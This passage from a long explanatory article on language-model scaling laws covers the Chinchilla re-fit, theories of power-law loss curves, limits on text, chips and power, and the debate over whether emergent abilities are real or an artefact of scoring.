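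| Infinitely large model, 300 billion tokens | 1.69 | 0 | 0.251 | 1.941 |

Most of Gopher's removable loss came from training on too little text. Doubling the model's size would lower the loss by only 0.011, while doubling its training text would lower it by 0.044. Even an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's text would only match Chinchilla's loss, and Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters.

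Going from 280 billion parameters to a trillion on the same 300 billion tokens would have taken more than three times as much compute and barely changed the loss. More text would have restored the gains, but someone who watched only parameter counts could easily have concluded that scaling had reached its limit. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the best trillion-parameter model would need about 21 trillion tokens, far more than anyone was using. Their fit mostly covers models trained on each text once, so it doesn't show how far repeated or machine-written text would stretch the supply.

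### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the parameters. Developers usually start with a high rate and lower it gradually, and the last part of this decline improves the model considerably. Kaplan and colleagues spread the decline over the full 131 billion tokens in every run. When they measured a model's loss after, say, 20 billion tokens, its learning rate was still high, so the loss was worse than if the decline had been scheduled to end there.

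This made short training runs look bad. It distorted the comparison most at small budgets, where a large model can train on very little data, so the best model size for those budgets appeared smaller than it was. At bigger budgets the runs came closer to the planned length and the error shrank, so the best size appeared to rise more steeply with compute than it does. Kaplan and colleagues had found that the choice of schedule hardly mattered, but only for models trained until their loss settled.

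The way Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters may matter more. They left out embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model stores for each token in its vocabulary, because the trends looked cleaner without them. This makes little difference for large models, but one of their small models had two layers and about 0.4 million parameters by their count, while its embeddings had more than 6 million. From that model to their 48-layer model of GPT-2's shape, size increases 3,750-fold by their count but only about 220-fold with embeddings included. Their count therefore greatly exaggerated the growth in model size. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes much of the disagreement to this choice and to the small size of the models.

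Extrapolating from small models causes another problem, because the line relating the best model size to compute is slightly curved. Many of the 2020 runs used models with fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of those in 2022 used more than 500 million, so extending a straight line from the smaller models gives a different estimate of the best size. Hoffmann and colleagues still saw the curve in their own data and warned that even their rule might recommend models that are too large.

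### What the re-fit changed

Chinchilla itself does not meet the balance condition of the published Chinchilla formula. The size side comes to 0.028 and the data side to 0.046, so under the formula, the model should have been smaller and trained on even more text. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reports that the formula implies about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues used 20, which agreed with their other two methods.

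DeepMind had not released its data, so Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 245 training runs from a chart in the paper, reading model size and compute from each dot's position and loss from its colour. They excluded five runs with unusually high losses, in which the models were trained on very little text for their size, then fitted the same formula to the other 240. The fit gave $E = 1.82$, $A = 482$, $B = 2085$, $\alpha = 0.348$ and $\beta = 0.366$.

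The original fit was wrong, as its authors later confirmed, because the fitting program stopped too early. The program averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made the remaining errors look small enough to ignore. This also explains why the published uncertainty was far too narrow, since justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs. Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 introduced a further error, inflating the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens.

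The three versions of the formula give these losses:

| Version | Irreducible loss | Gopher | Chinchilla | Infinitely large model, 300 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 1.69 | 1.99 | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| Published, unrounded | 1.69 | 1.97 | 1.92 | 1.91 |
| Re-fit | 1.82 | 2.00 | 1.97 | 1.95 |

The tie between Chinchilla and the infinitely large model is a result of rounding. In the other two versions, the infinite model has a lower loss, by at most about 0.025. The argument about saturation still holds, because in every version unlimited size would lower Gopher's loss by only about 0.05. The re-fit also makes Chinchilla look well designed, since the two sides of the balance condition are almost equal, at about 0.028 each. It also supports the main advice of 2022 better than the original fit did, which was that model size and the amount of training text should grow together.

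Besiroglu and colleagues' fit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, so the exact ratio remains uncertain. They also had to read the losses from colours, which limited their precision to about 0.01.

Later work has given more reasons to be careful with these fits. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that the Chinchilla paper's descriptions of its models leave their sizes uncertain by up to 15.2 percent, but that its main results still hold. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling and found that most omit details needed to reproduce the fit. The choice of formula, training setup and fitting program can each change the conclusion, including the best ratio of tokens to parameters. Lilian Weng, a former head of safety research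 at OpenAI, treats scaling laws mainly as a tool for dividing compute between model size and data. Her *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (2026) includes a section on the practical difficulty of fitting them, with a toy simulation. The Chinese technology outlet DeepTech深科技, in *翁荔最新博文深度拆解Scaling Laws* (2026), summed up her post in a headline calling the industry's most trusted formula less reliable than people think.

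Two research groups with different data found smooth curves, and both found that making a model larger helps little unless its training text also grows. The headline is too harsh if it refers to this general pattern. The fits are much less reliable when someone extrapolates them a thousandfold or reads meaning into a single constant.

### Why are the curves power laws?

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues said they had no solid theory for any of their scaling laws. They compared the laws to the ideal gas law, which describes a gas without following its molecules, and hoped someone would find what plays the role of molecules in theirs. According to *scaling laws literature review*, older theories often predicted that the removable loss would fall as $1/D$ or $1/\sqrt{D}$, which conflicts with experimental results.

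One newer idea is that predicting text takes many separate skills, a few of them useful all the time and most of them rarely. The quantization model of Eric Michaud and colleagues, one of the theories that Besiroglu and colleagues mention, assumes that a network learns these skills in order of usefulness. Suppose the $k$-th skill reduces the loss by an amount proportional to $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$. A network with room for $n$ skills learns the first $n$, and the loss from all the others is roughly proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. If the number of skills grows in proportion to the parameters, this remaining loss follows a power law in model size. Even if the model gained each skill abruptly, the total loss would still appear to fall smoothly because there are so many skills.

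The data exponent might also come directly from the statistics of text. The web explainer *scaling laws* describes work by Cagnetta, Raventós, Ganguli and Wyart (2026), who predict the exponent from statistics that can be measured in the text. One is how quickly the next token becomes easier to guess given more of the preceding text. Another is how quickly the link between two tokens weakens as the distance between them grows. In a small dataset, noise hides the weak links, so a model can learn only the strong ones. With more text, it can learn weaker links over longer distances and use more of the context, which lowers the loss by however much the extra context helps.

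Liu attributes part of the loss to the network's limited width. At each token, a model of width $m$ holds a list of $m$ numbers, which must represent far more than $m$ features of the text. The features therefore overlap and interfere, which researchers call superposition. Two random directions in a space of $m$ dimensions have a squared overlap of about $1/m$ on average, so wider models have less interference, and Liu finds that this part of the loss falls as $1/m$. A network's parameter count $N$ grows roughly as its depth times the square of its width. If depth and width grow in proportion, $1/m$ scales as $N^{-1/3}$, and the exponent is close to the 0.34 and 0.348 in the two fits. Liu attributes another part of the loss to the layers, which reduce error mainly by averaging, much as repeated measurements do.

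These explanations can all be partly right, since the size and data terms may have different causes. The prediction from text statistics is the most impressive evidence because it uses measurements made without training a model. A match with one-third is weaker evidence because a theorist who already knows the answer can often find an argument that leads to it.

*A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) may offer the most useful theory for judging whether scaling will plateau. It analyses a network simple enough to solve by hand. The network's loss falls as a power law because the strength of successive patterns in the data does too. If the patterns run out, the power law ends and performance levels off. Nobody knows whether the patterns in human text run out, or how far away that point would be.

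### Why the irreducible loss is hard to know

Any trained model's loss on a text is an upper limit on that text's irreducible loss. If a model reaches 1.9, the irreducible loss can't be higher than 1.9. But no experiment gives a lower limit, because a better model may always be possible. Researchers have to estimate $E$ by extending a curve beyond their data. The loss scale in the Chinchilla chart runs from 2.00 to 5.00, so both estimates of $E$ lie below that range.

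Formulas with different floors can fit the same results. For a model with one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the unrounded original formula predicts a loss of 2.531 and the re-fit predicts 2.530. No practical experiment at that size could tell them apart, yet their floors differ by 0.12. A higher floor with a steeper curve looks almost the same as a lower floor with a gentler one until the models get much larger. Five of the 245 runs are also enough to change the estimated floor, $E$. It rose from 1.82 to 1.89 when Besiroglu and colleagues put those outliers back in.

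The similarity between Kaplan and colleagues' guess of 1.7 for the floor and Hoffmann and colleagues' finding of 1.69 does not establish that the floor is near 1.7. The two studies used different text and split it into tokens differently, so their losses are not on the same scale. The guess of 1.7 also came from a crossing point that rounding alone can move to 1.5. *a quick note on ai scaling asymptotes* points to a follow-up by many of the 2020 researchers that separated reducible from irreducible loss for several kinds of data, but apparently gave no irreducible figure for language.

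The floor also depends on how much preceding text the predictor can use. Hoffmann and colleagues define $E$ for a predictor limited to a fixed maximum length of text. Someone who has read the first half of a novel can guess the next word better than someone who has read only the page before that word, so a longer context window could lower $E$ without any change to the text.

The floor does not mark human ability either. On the 2020 dataset, a loss of 1.7 per token is about 0.57 bits per character, somewhat better than the 0.7 that Gwern gave for human readers. If both rough figures are right, a model could predict text better than people do and still have room to improve.

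The uncertainty matters most for forecasts. Chinchilla still had 0.25 of removable loss by the published formula, but only 0.16 by the re-fit. Using ten times as much compute, divided well between model size and data, would cut the total loss by about 4 percent by the published formula and about 3 percent by the re-fit. The 2020 law predicts a fall of 11 percent at every scale. OpenAI's 2026 figures are also hard to interpret because nobody outside the company knows the floor for its test text, so a fall of 3 percent could be a large or small share of what is left to learn.

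## Are training data and hardware running out?

By the Chinchilla rule, a developer with a hundred times more compute needs about ten times more text to make the best use of it. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026), training compute for the most advanced language models grows fivefold a year, so their developers should need a little over twice as much text each year as the year before. The web grows by only 3 percent a year, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025). Unless developers find substitutes for new text, either the text will run out or compute will stop growing first.

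### How much text is there?

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a study from Epoch AI, predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. It estimated the supply at about 10 trillion tokens, assuming a roughly even mix of web pages and curated sources such as books and scientific papers. The forecast failed. In 2024 Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than the estimated supply. In a revision that year, Villalobos and colleagues cited two findings that had changed their minds: carefully filtered web pages can make better training text than curated collections, and models can train on the same text several times with little harm.

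The new estimate starts from the size of Google's index, estimated at about 250 billion web pages. The average page in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number changes the total to 510 trillion, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Filtering experiments suggest that only 10 to 40 percent of this text is worth training on, so the estimate includes only that share, multiplied by between two and five because models can reuse text. The result is the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

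In 2024 the largest known datasets had 10 to 15 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate a single training run would use the whole stock of text in about 2028, and the forecast's 80 percent range is 2026 to 2032. The date also depends on how much developers overtrain, which means training a smaller model on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Many do this because smaller models are cheaper to run once customers start using them. At five times the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters, the text lasts until 2027, and at a hundred times the ratio it would have lasted only until 2025.

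The little that companies have disclosed since then fits the trend. According to *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026), Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages, 2.4 times as many tokens as Llama 3 had a year earlier. Alibaba gave no figure for the later Qwen3.8, so outsiders can't tell whether the growth has continued.

New sources of human text look disappointing. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025) counts 248 to 311 billion tokens in more than a million digitised volumes from Harvard's library, about a thousandth of the 300 trillion. Social media platforms and messaging apps hold far more, perhaps a quadrillion tokens each, but Villalobos and colleagues expected all of it to delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, and using it would violate its writers' privacy. They also calculated that paying ten million people to type eight hours a day would produce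 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

Progress could continue after the text ran out, because developers could keep making models larger while training them on the same 300 trillion tokens. By the Chinchilla formula, this can bring improvements equivalent to up to about two more tenfold increases in compute before the gains level off.

### Reading the same text again

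Most early large language models read each text once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, the largest with about 9 billion parameters, to find out what further passes are worth. One model with 8.7 billion parameters read 44 billion tokens four times. Its loss was only 0.5 percent higher than that of a model of the same size that read 178 billion different tokens once. To describe how the benefit fades, they replaced the number of tokens in the Chinchilla formula with an effective number:

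$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

Here $U$ is the number of different tokens, $R$ is the number of passes after the first, and $R^{*}$ is a fitted constant of about 15. By this formula, four passes through the same text are worth one pass through 3.7 times as much fresh text. Sixteen passes are worth about 10.5 times as much, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times as much. Mixing Python code into the training text could also double the effective amount of data, even when the models were tested on ordinary language.

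The formula levels off but never turns upwards, whereas real models get worse when they overfit, memorising their training text at the expense of predicting anything else. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore add a penalty to the loss. In its simplest form it is

$$P \cdot R \cdot \frac{N}{U}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $P$ a fitted constant. A large model with little text overfits fastest. This reverses the advice of Muennighoff and colleagues, who wanted developers to put extra compute into more passes ahead of more parameters. Lovelace and colleagues tested both recommendations with 500 million different tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. The older formula recommended 950 million parameters and seven passes, which gave a perplexity of 19.3. Theirs recommended 2.2 billion parameters and three passes,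 and perplexity fell to 17.7.

Chai and Xiong (2026, *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*) measured the value of repetition by comparing models trained on repeated text with models of the same size trained only on fresh text. On the second pass, a token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of all the repeated tokens fell to half that of a fresh token after roughly $2.7\,(D/N)^{0.24}$ passes, where $D$ is the number of tokens read, including repeats, and $N$ is the number of parameters. That is about five passes at Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300. At Chinchilla's ratio, five passes over a dataset are therefore worth about as much as one pass over three times as much fresh text, which is within the range that Villalobos and colleagues had assumed.

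These experiments used tiny models by commercial standards, but one result suggests that they may still be a guide to larger ones. On a fixed body of text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When the text grew along with the model, the best number barely changed. It seems to depend on the amount of text per parameter, and a large company's models have far more text and far more parameters.

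Chai and Xiong also found a plateau. According to their fit, a model trained on 500 million unique tokens reaches its lowest loss with 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes over the data. Using more compute to add parameters or passes beyond that point makes the model worse. But they used the same training method throughout, and a better method can move the plateau.

Kim and colleagues studied how well models can learn from only 200 million tokens of text with unlimited compute. With standard methods, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then increased weight decay, which discourages memorising by pulling every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, to as much as 30 times its usual value. The loss then kept falling as models grew, towards an estimated 3.43 for an infinitely large model. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained models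 lowered that limit to 3.27, and using larger models as well as more of them lowered it further. They estimated that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match this. Running many models at once takes a lot of compute, but a single small model trained to imitate eight of them kept 83 percent of the benefit.

None of these methods removes the limit. A fivefold saving of text would delay it by just under two years if datasets kept growing 2.4-fold a year, as they had been. Kim and colleagues expect the saving to hold with more text, but Qwen3's training set was 180,000 times larger than theirs.

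### Can models write their own training text?

Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. Training on such text risks model collapse, in which the text becomes more uniform and less realistic as each model learns from the output of the one before. This can happen when each model produces rare phrases and unusual ideas a little less often than they appeared in its training text, so the next model's training text contains even fewer.

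In the early experiments that Villalobos and colleagues review, the damage came from training repeatedly on model output. Keeping human text in the mixture or making the generated text more varied reduced it. Synthetic data worked best in mathematics, programming and games, where a computer can check the answers. AlphaGeometry, for example, learned to solve geometry problems entirely from synthetic data. Checking adds information the generating model lacked, because it separates correct attempts from incorrect ones, but there is no such check for ordinary prose.

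Companies now mostly use a milder form of synthetic text, in which a model rewrites human documents as, say, tutorials or lists of questions and answers. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) fitted a scaling law for this method that also accounts for the compute spent on rewriting. The best share of rewrites rose with compute, from under 10 percent of the training text at 3 × 10¹⁸ operations to 32 percent at 10²². They tested the law by training a model with 22 billion parameters at 10²² operations, and its loss was within 1.1 percent of the prediction. The model averaged 0.983 bits per byte (lower is better) on 16 collections of text, compared with 1.061 for a model trained only on human text. On 10 of the 16, it also beat the model that had written the rewrites, even though that model had taken about ten times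 as much compute to train.

That result is weaker than it looks as evidence that synthetic text can replace human text. The rewriting model was trained on 11 trillion tokens, including a lot of code that the new model's human text lacked. A third of the average improvement comes from one collection of programming languages. On C4, a standard collection of web pages, the rewrites made almost no difference.

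A second experiment removes most of this outside help. Roberts and colleagues trained a rewriter on 5 billion tokens of human text, then trained a new model of the same size on the original text and the rewrites together. The rewriter's only outside help was 1,000 documents that a stronger model had rewritten as examples. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, the model trained on the mixture beat the best model that had only reread the human text. On question-answering tests, however, rereading stayed ahead until the compute budget exceeded six passes over the human text.

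Rewriting can't add many facts under these conditions, so it probably helps by letting the model learn more from the same text with less overfitting. One would expect collapse to be mild here, because the text was rewritten only once and most of the mixtures kept the human originals. The benefit may also shrink as the human text improves, since rewrites helped less when Roberts and colleagues started from a different collection. They mention earlier work in which synthetic mathematics stopped helping after about 300 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of Qwen3's training set. Rewriting looks like a good way to stretch the supply, perhaps several times over, but it is much less clear whether it could replace new human text for a decade.

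### How much progress has come from better text?

Developers have also become better at choosing which text to train on. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the effect of better data from that of improvements in the models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe (the network's design and training procedure) and a public dataset. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an openly documented model. The earliest dataset is OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the latest is UltraFineWeb, which applies a trained filter to a far larger part of the web. They then trained models using combinations of recipes and datasets from different years, with up to 10¹⁹ operations per model.

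The researchers couldn't fairly compare losses because the models had learned from different kinds of text. Instead, they compared scores on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests. At 10¹⁹ operations, switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one improved scores as much as using 12.0 times the compute, and changing the recipe improved them as much as using 3.7 times the compute. The two gains were mostly independent, since adding one effect for the recipe to another for the dataset accounts for 88 percent of the variation in scores. Multiplying the gains gives about 44-fold over six years, or a little under twofold a year.

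The largest known training run used about 50 million times as much compute as the largest of these. Patel and Han give two reasons to think the result would change with size. First, small models have limited capacity, so the quality of their training data matters a great deal, while a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality, especially if strict filtering would mean training on the remainder dozens of times. Second, many improvements to model design don't make training more efficient but keep it from breaking down or running out of memory as models and chip clusters grow, which small experiments don't test.

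Another limit is that the experiment can't show what happens when there isn't enough text. Under the Chinchilla rule, 10¹⁹ operations would train a model of about 290 million parameters on about 6 billion tokens. Even the 2019 dataset could supply that many, so the 12-fold gain comes from better text. The tests may also overstate the newer datasets' advantage. A filter that picks pages because they improve a model's test scores should do particularly well on tests of the same kind.

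Even so, the finding matters for the plateau argument. If most of the efficiency gains in pretraining came from sorting web pages, those gains could stall, because a fixed collection can only be sorted so well. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data and say they have no particular reason to expect such a stall.

### Power, chips and money

In August 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could go on growing fourfold a year until 2030, which would mean a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 took. For each of four possible obstacles it estimated the largest run that would still be feasible:

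| Obstacle | Largest training run by 2030, in operations |
|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

The estimate for power started from Llama 3.1, whose training took 4 × 10²⁵ operations on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, drawing 27 megawatts. A run 5,000 times larger would need about 200 times the power, or 6 gigawatts, if chips became more efficient and training lasted longer. Latency is a limit because training steps must happen in sequence, and each takes some minimum time however many chips share the work. The range for data is so wide partly because it includes images, video and sound. Epoch AI concluded that the run was probably feasible, and that power would be the first limit, followed by chips.

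By 2026 chip production had expanded enormously, but its growth had slowed. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, compared with about sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. Epoch AI believes the bottleneck in 2025 was memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into one unit, rather than the processors themselves.

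Single sites have grown faster. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, rising from the equivalent of 80,000 H100s to 760,000 in May 2026. At that point, Epoch AI expected SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million in July. The largest site it lists for the start of 2028 would have 3.7 million.

Training compute can't grow fivefold a year forever if the supply of new chips grows only 2.5-fold. For now, as Epoch AI points out, the leading companies can make up the difference by taking a larger share of the world's chips, but once they can't expand that share, their growth depends on total production. Epoch AI also finds that training runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year and would reach about nine months around 2027, after which it makes more sense to wait for better chips and methods than to train for longer. *Slowdown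 After 2028*, a forum post, predicts that growth in training compute will slow three- to fourfold after 2027 to 2029, at about the time natural text runs out. In that case, another increase as large as the one since ChatGPT would take 20 to 25 years.

The cost of a single training run is not yet the obstacle to scaling. An Epoch AI study of 45 leading models found that training costs had grown 2.4-fold a year, and the most expensive known run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4, as Poleg shows in *The price of the frontier*. But Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, a $500 million run would use little more than 1 percent of a year's spending. A larger pretraining run still has to compete for that money with customers' use, experiments and the growing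 cost of reinforcement learning.

Paying for the whole build-out is harder. Epoch AI puts the industry's capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year. In June 2026, its *AI data centers* page projected that the five largest cloud companies' investment would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, so they would need to draw on reserves, lenders or shareholders. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, considered growth feasible to the end of the decade, but listed a change in investor sentiment as one of the most credible things that could interrupt it.

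### Which limit comes first?

Text and hardware can be put on the same scale by asking how much compute a training run would use by the time it had read all the usable text. The answer follows from the rule of six operations per parameter per token:

| Usable text, counting reuse | At 20 tokens per parameter (Chinchilla) | At 100 tokens per parameter (overtrained) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion tokens | 3 × 10²⁷ | 6 × 10²⁶ |
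| 300 trillion tokens | 2.7 × 10²⁸ | 5.4 × 10²⁷ |
| 1,000 trillion tokens | 3 × 10²⁹ | 6 × 10²⁸ |

The largest training run known to Epoch AI in July 2026 was Grok 4's, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. On the central estimate, there is enough text for runs 10 to 50 times larger. A site with 1.1 million H100 equivalents, running for 72 days at the same efficiency as Llama 3.1's cluster, which ran for the same time, could perform about 2.8 × 10²⁷ operations, which is still below the low end of that range. So hardware, and the choice of what to use it for, probably still limits the size of pretraining runs.

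Text could also become a limit within a few years. The same site running for nine months would pass 10²⁸ operations, more than the overtrained model could use. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, it would reach the two central figures in early 2027 and early 2028. If it grew only as fast as chip sales, it would reach them in 2028 and 2030.

It is uncertain which limit will come first, because training compute rises with the square of the amount of text. A tenfold uncertainty about the stock of text becomes a hundredfold uncertainty about the largest useful run, and at the low end an overtrained model would already be short of text. The same relationship makes substitutes for text valuable. If the fivefold saving that Kim and colleagues found held for the largest models, it would raise every figure in the table 25-fold. That equals two years'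 growth at the present rate, so general web text may last until about 2030. Much less text is available for code, mathematics, medicine and languages other than English, and *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) already describes data in these areas as acutely scarce.

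## Do new abilities appear suddenly with scale, or do the tests make it look so?

Even if developers find enough text and chips to keep lowering the loss, the loss alone doesn't show what the next model will be able to do. In 2020 dxu and nostalgebraist disagreed about whether a few of GPT-3's graphs showed sudden jumps in ability or only noise. Researchers have since argued over the same question with far more data, calling such jumps "emergence".

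People who call an ability emergent may mean that it appears abruptly as models grow, that nobody could have predicted it, or that it differs in kind from anything smaller models do. One of these claims can be true without the others. Water boils abruptly but at a predictable temperature, share prices mostly move in small steps but hardly anyone can forecast them, and a child who takes two years to learn to read gains a new kind of ability without any jump. Much of the dispute comes from treating evidence about one claim as if it settled the others.

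### The jumps of 2022

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave the usual definition of an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. In practice, they looked for graphs on which scores stay near chance and then rise well above it. They showed eight such graphs for tasks given with a few examples in the prompt, covering five model families: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. They also listed methods that help only above a certain model size, such as having the model write out its steps.

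| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 8-digit numbers, after training to write out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million | 9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2 × 10²² |
| Solving maths word problems better by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1 × 10²³ |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3 × 10²³ |
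| MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers | Gopher | 280 billion | 5 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The word-sense test is the best example for those who expect more from scale. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it, and OpenAI suggested that the cause might be GPT-3's design, which reads text in only one direction. Google's PaLM had the same kind of design, but its score jumped between a version trained with about as much compute as GPT-3 and one trained with nearly nine times as much. GPT-3 apparently failed because it was too small, not because of its design.

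Two members of the team also sorted the 210 tasks in BIG-Bench by hand. Scores rose smoothly on 58 tasks and jumped on 67, including 42 where only PaLM models did better than chance. No model beat chance on 45, among them sudoku and Python programming. The remaining 40 fitted none of these groups, some because they had too few questions and a few because larger models did worse. There was no clear pattern to the jumps, and scores on arithmetic tasks, the best-known example, jumped less often than the team had expected.

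The sizes in the table depend on the model as well as the ability. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA, both more than twice its size, did not. Wei and colleagues thought better training text might be the reason. The graphs also have wide gaps between the largest models. The largest GPT-3 used about 14 times as much compute as the next largest, and the largest Chinchilla used about 66 times as much as the next largest. A steady climb across such a gap would look like a jump.

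### How scoring can produce a jump

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability $p$, and the test gives a point only if all $n$ tokens are right. If errors are independent, then

$$\text{share of exact matches} \approx p^{\,n}$$

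while the average number of wrong tokens is $n(1-p)$. For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens per answer | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

As a model improves steadily from the top row to the bottom, its exact-match score barely changes for most of the way. On a test with only 100 questions, the model in the top row would most likely score zero, and a researcher might conclude that it couldn't do the task at all. Multiple-choice tests have a similar effect, since a model gets a point only when it gives the correct option the highest probability. If a question has two options and the model's probability for the correct one rises from 0.45 to 0.55, its score on that question goes from zero to one.

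Independence is a simplification, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, because one error in a sum often leads to another. They tested the idea by having four GPT-3 models, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Exact-match scores jumped with model size when the answers had four or five digits. When the team rescored the same answers by how many tokens would have to change to correct them, performance improved smoothly with size. When they went back to exact match and used many more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. This is their most convincing result, because it keeps the original scoring method and shows that the small models had some ability all along.

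For BIG-Bench they had to rely mostly on published scores. At most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence, and more than 92 percent of the jumps that Wei had listed by hand came from exact-match or multiple-choice scoring. That percentage would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench tasks that use those two metrics, because if most tasks use them, most jumps will too. The team also rescored tasks on which LaMDA had jumped, using the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities, and the jumps disappeared.

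The researchers also produced jumps on purpose in networks that process images. In one experiment, networks compressed and reconstructed small photographs, and the error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the team instead counted only the pictures whose error was below a chosen cutoff, an ability seemed to appear suddenly. They produced a similar jump with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every character in a set correctly. These experiments show that scoring can create a jump, but not that it created any particular jump in a language model. The team wrote that some of the claimed abilities appeared to be mirages and that others might still be real.

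### What a smooth measure leaves unexplained

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They examined six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA's scores jumped, and found that the loss on the correct answers had been falling even while the scores stayed near chance. They did not think this made the jumps predictable, since they could not tell from the loss when the scores would start to rise. The jumps also remained when they rescored three tasks with metrics that give partial credit, such as BLEU and ROUGE, which compare the wording of an answer with a reference answer. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that these metrics are also sensitive to small changes in the error rate. BLEU, for example, can give zero to a perfect three-word answer because it counts matching runs of four words.

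Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the Stanford work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence. One difficulty is that people often care about the all-or-nothing result, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong and a program with one wrong character may not run. A smooth measure found after the jump shows that the model was improving beforehand, but forecasters can use it only if they pick it in advance, extrapolate it, and know how to convert it into the result that matters. The conversion is roughly $p^n$ for an exact match of $n$ tokens, each correct with probability $p$, but nobody has a comparable formula for a task such as planning a week's work.

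Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found jumps that persisted under smoother scoring. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and plotted scores on 12 tests against loss instead of model size. Three models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters fell on almost the same curve, so a small model trained long enough to match a larger one's loss did about as well on the tests. Scores improved from the start on eight tests, but on the other four they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, before improving. Those four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, the GSM8K school maths problems and their Chinese translation.

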